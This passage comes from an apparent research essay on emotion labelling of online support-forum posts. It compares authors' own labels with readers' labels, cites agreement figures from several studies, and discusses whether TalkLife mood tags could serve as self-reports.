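One possible explanation is that word counts work better when the text describes the feeling the person is rating, as a dream report does, than when the person is just talking at around the time of the rating. If so, LIWC would suit an opening post about a bad night better than a reply giving advice about medication. This is a guess, since none of these studies used support-forum posts.

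### Is the author the better judge?

An author's label is also a report, often made well after the post was written. In the 2025 study, authors labelled posts that were between a day and a year old. By then, some were reading their posts almost as an outside reader would, though they remembered the context better. They also labelled the emotions the post expressed, not the ones they had felt. The gap the study found is therefore between two views of what the post expressed, and it doesn't show how far either view was from what the author felt.

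In El-Tawil and colleagues' second dataset, actors rated their own emotions after watching recordings of themselves. Their positivity ratings agreed with outside raters' at 0.78, compared with 0.30 for the monologue speakers, who rated themselves at the time. The actors may have agreed more because rating themselves afterward let them judge from the outside, as observers do. But they were also performing emotions for others to recognize, so the comparison can't separate the two possible causes.

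Authors may not label their posts consistently either. Li, Zhou and colleagues checked the authors' labels and judged that 9.2% had no reasonable basis in the post. They kept those labels because an outsider can't rule out that the author felt that way. Nobody asked the authors to label their posts a second time. If their second labels agreed only moderately with their first, no reader or model could be expected to score much higher.

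Some mismatches may not be errors. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes two reasons why annotators choose different but related emotions. A passage may carry both emotions, or the annotators may draw the boundary between the two labels in different places. An author and a reader can differ for the same reasons.

Which standard matters more depends on how the label will be used. Readers' labels are a sensible standard for moderation, because a moderator has to respond to what a post communicates to other people. If a member writes a cheerful post while feeling desperate, a label that matches the readers' will miss the desperation, but so would a careful moderator who had only the post. A study needs members' own reports to show that they felt better after getting replies, which the caregiver study came close to claiming.

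Writers' own reports of their emotions could be fairly easy to collect. Users of TalkLife, the platform that Smirnov and colleagues studied, already tag their mood when they post, so a team could compare those tags with the labels that readers and tools give the same posts. The tags are public, though, and some users will choose the mood they want others to see.
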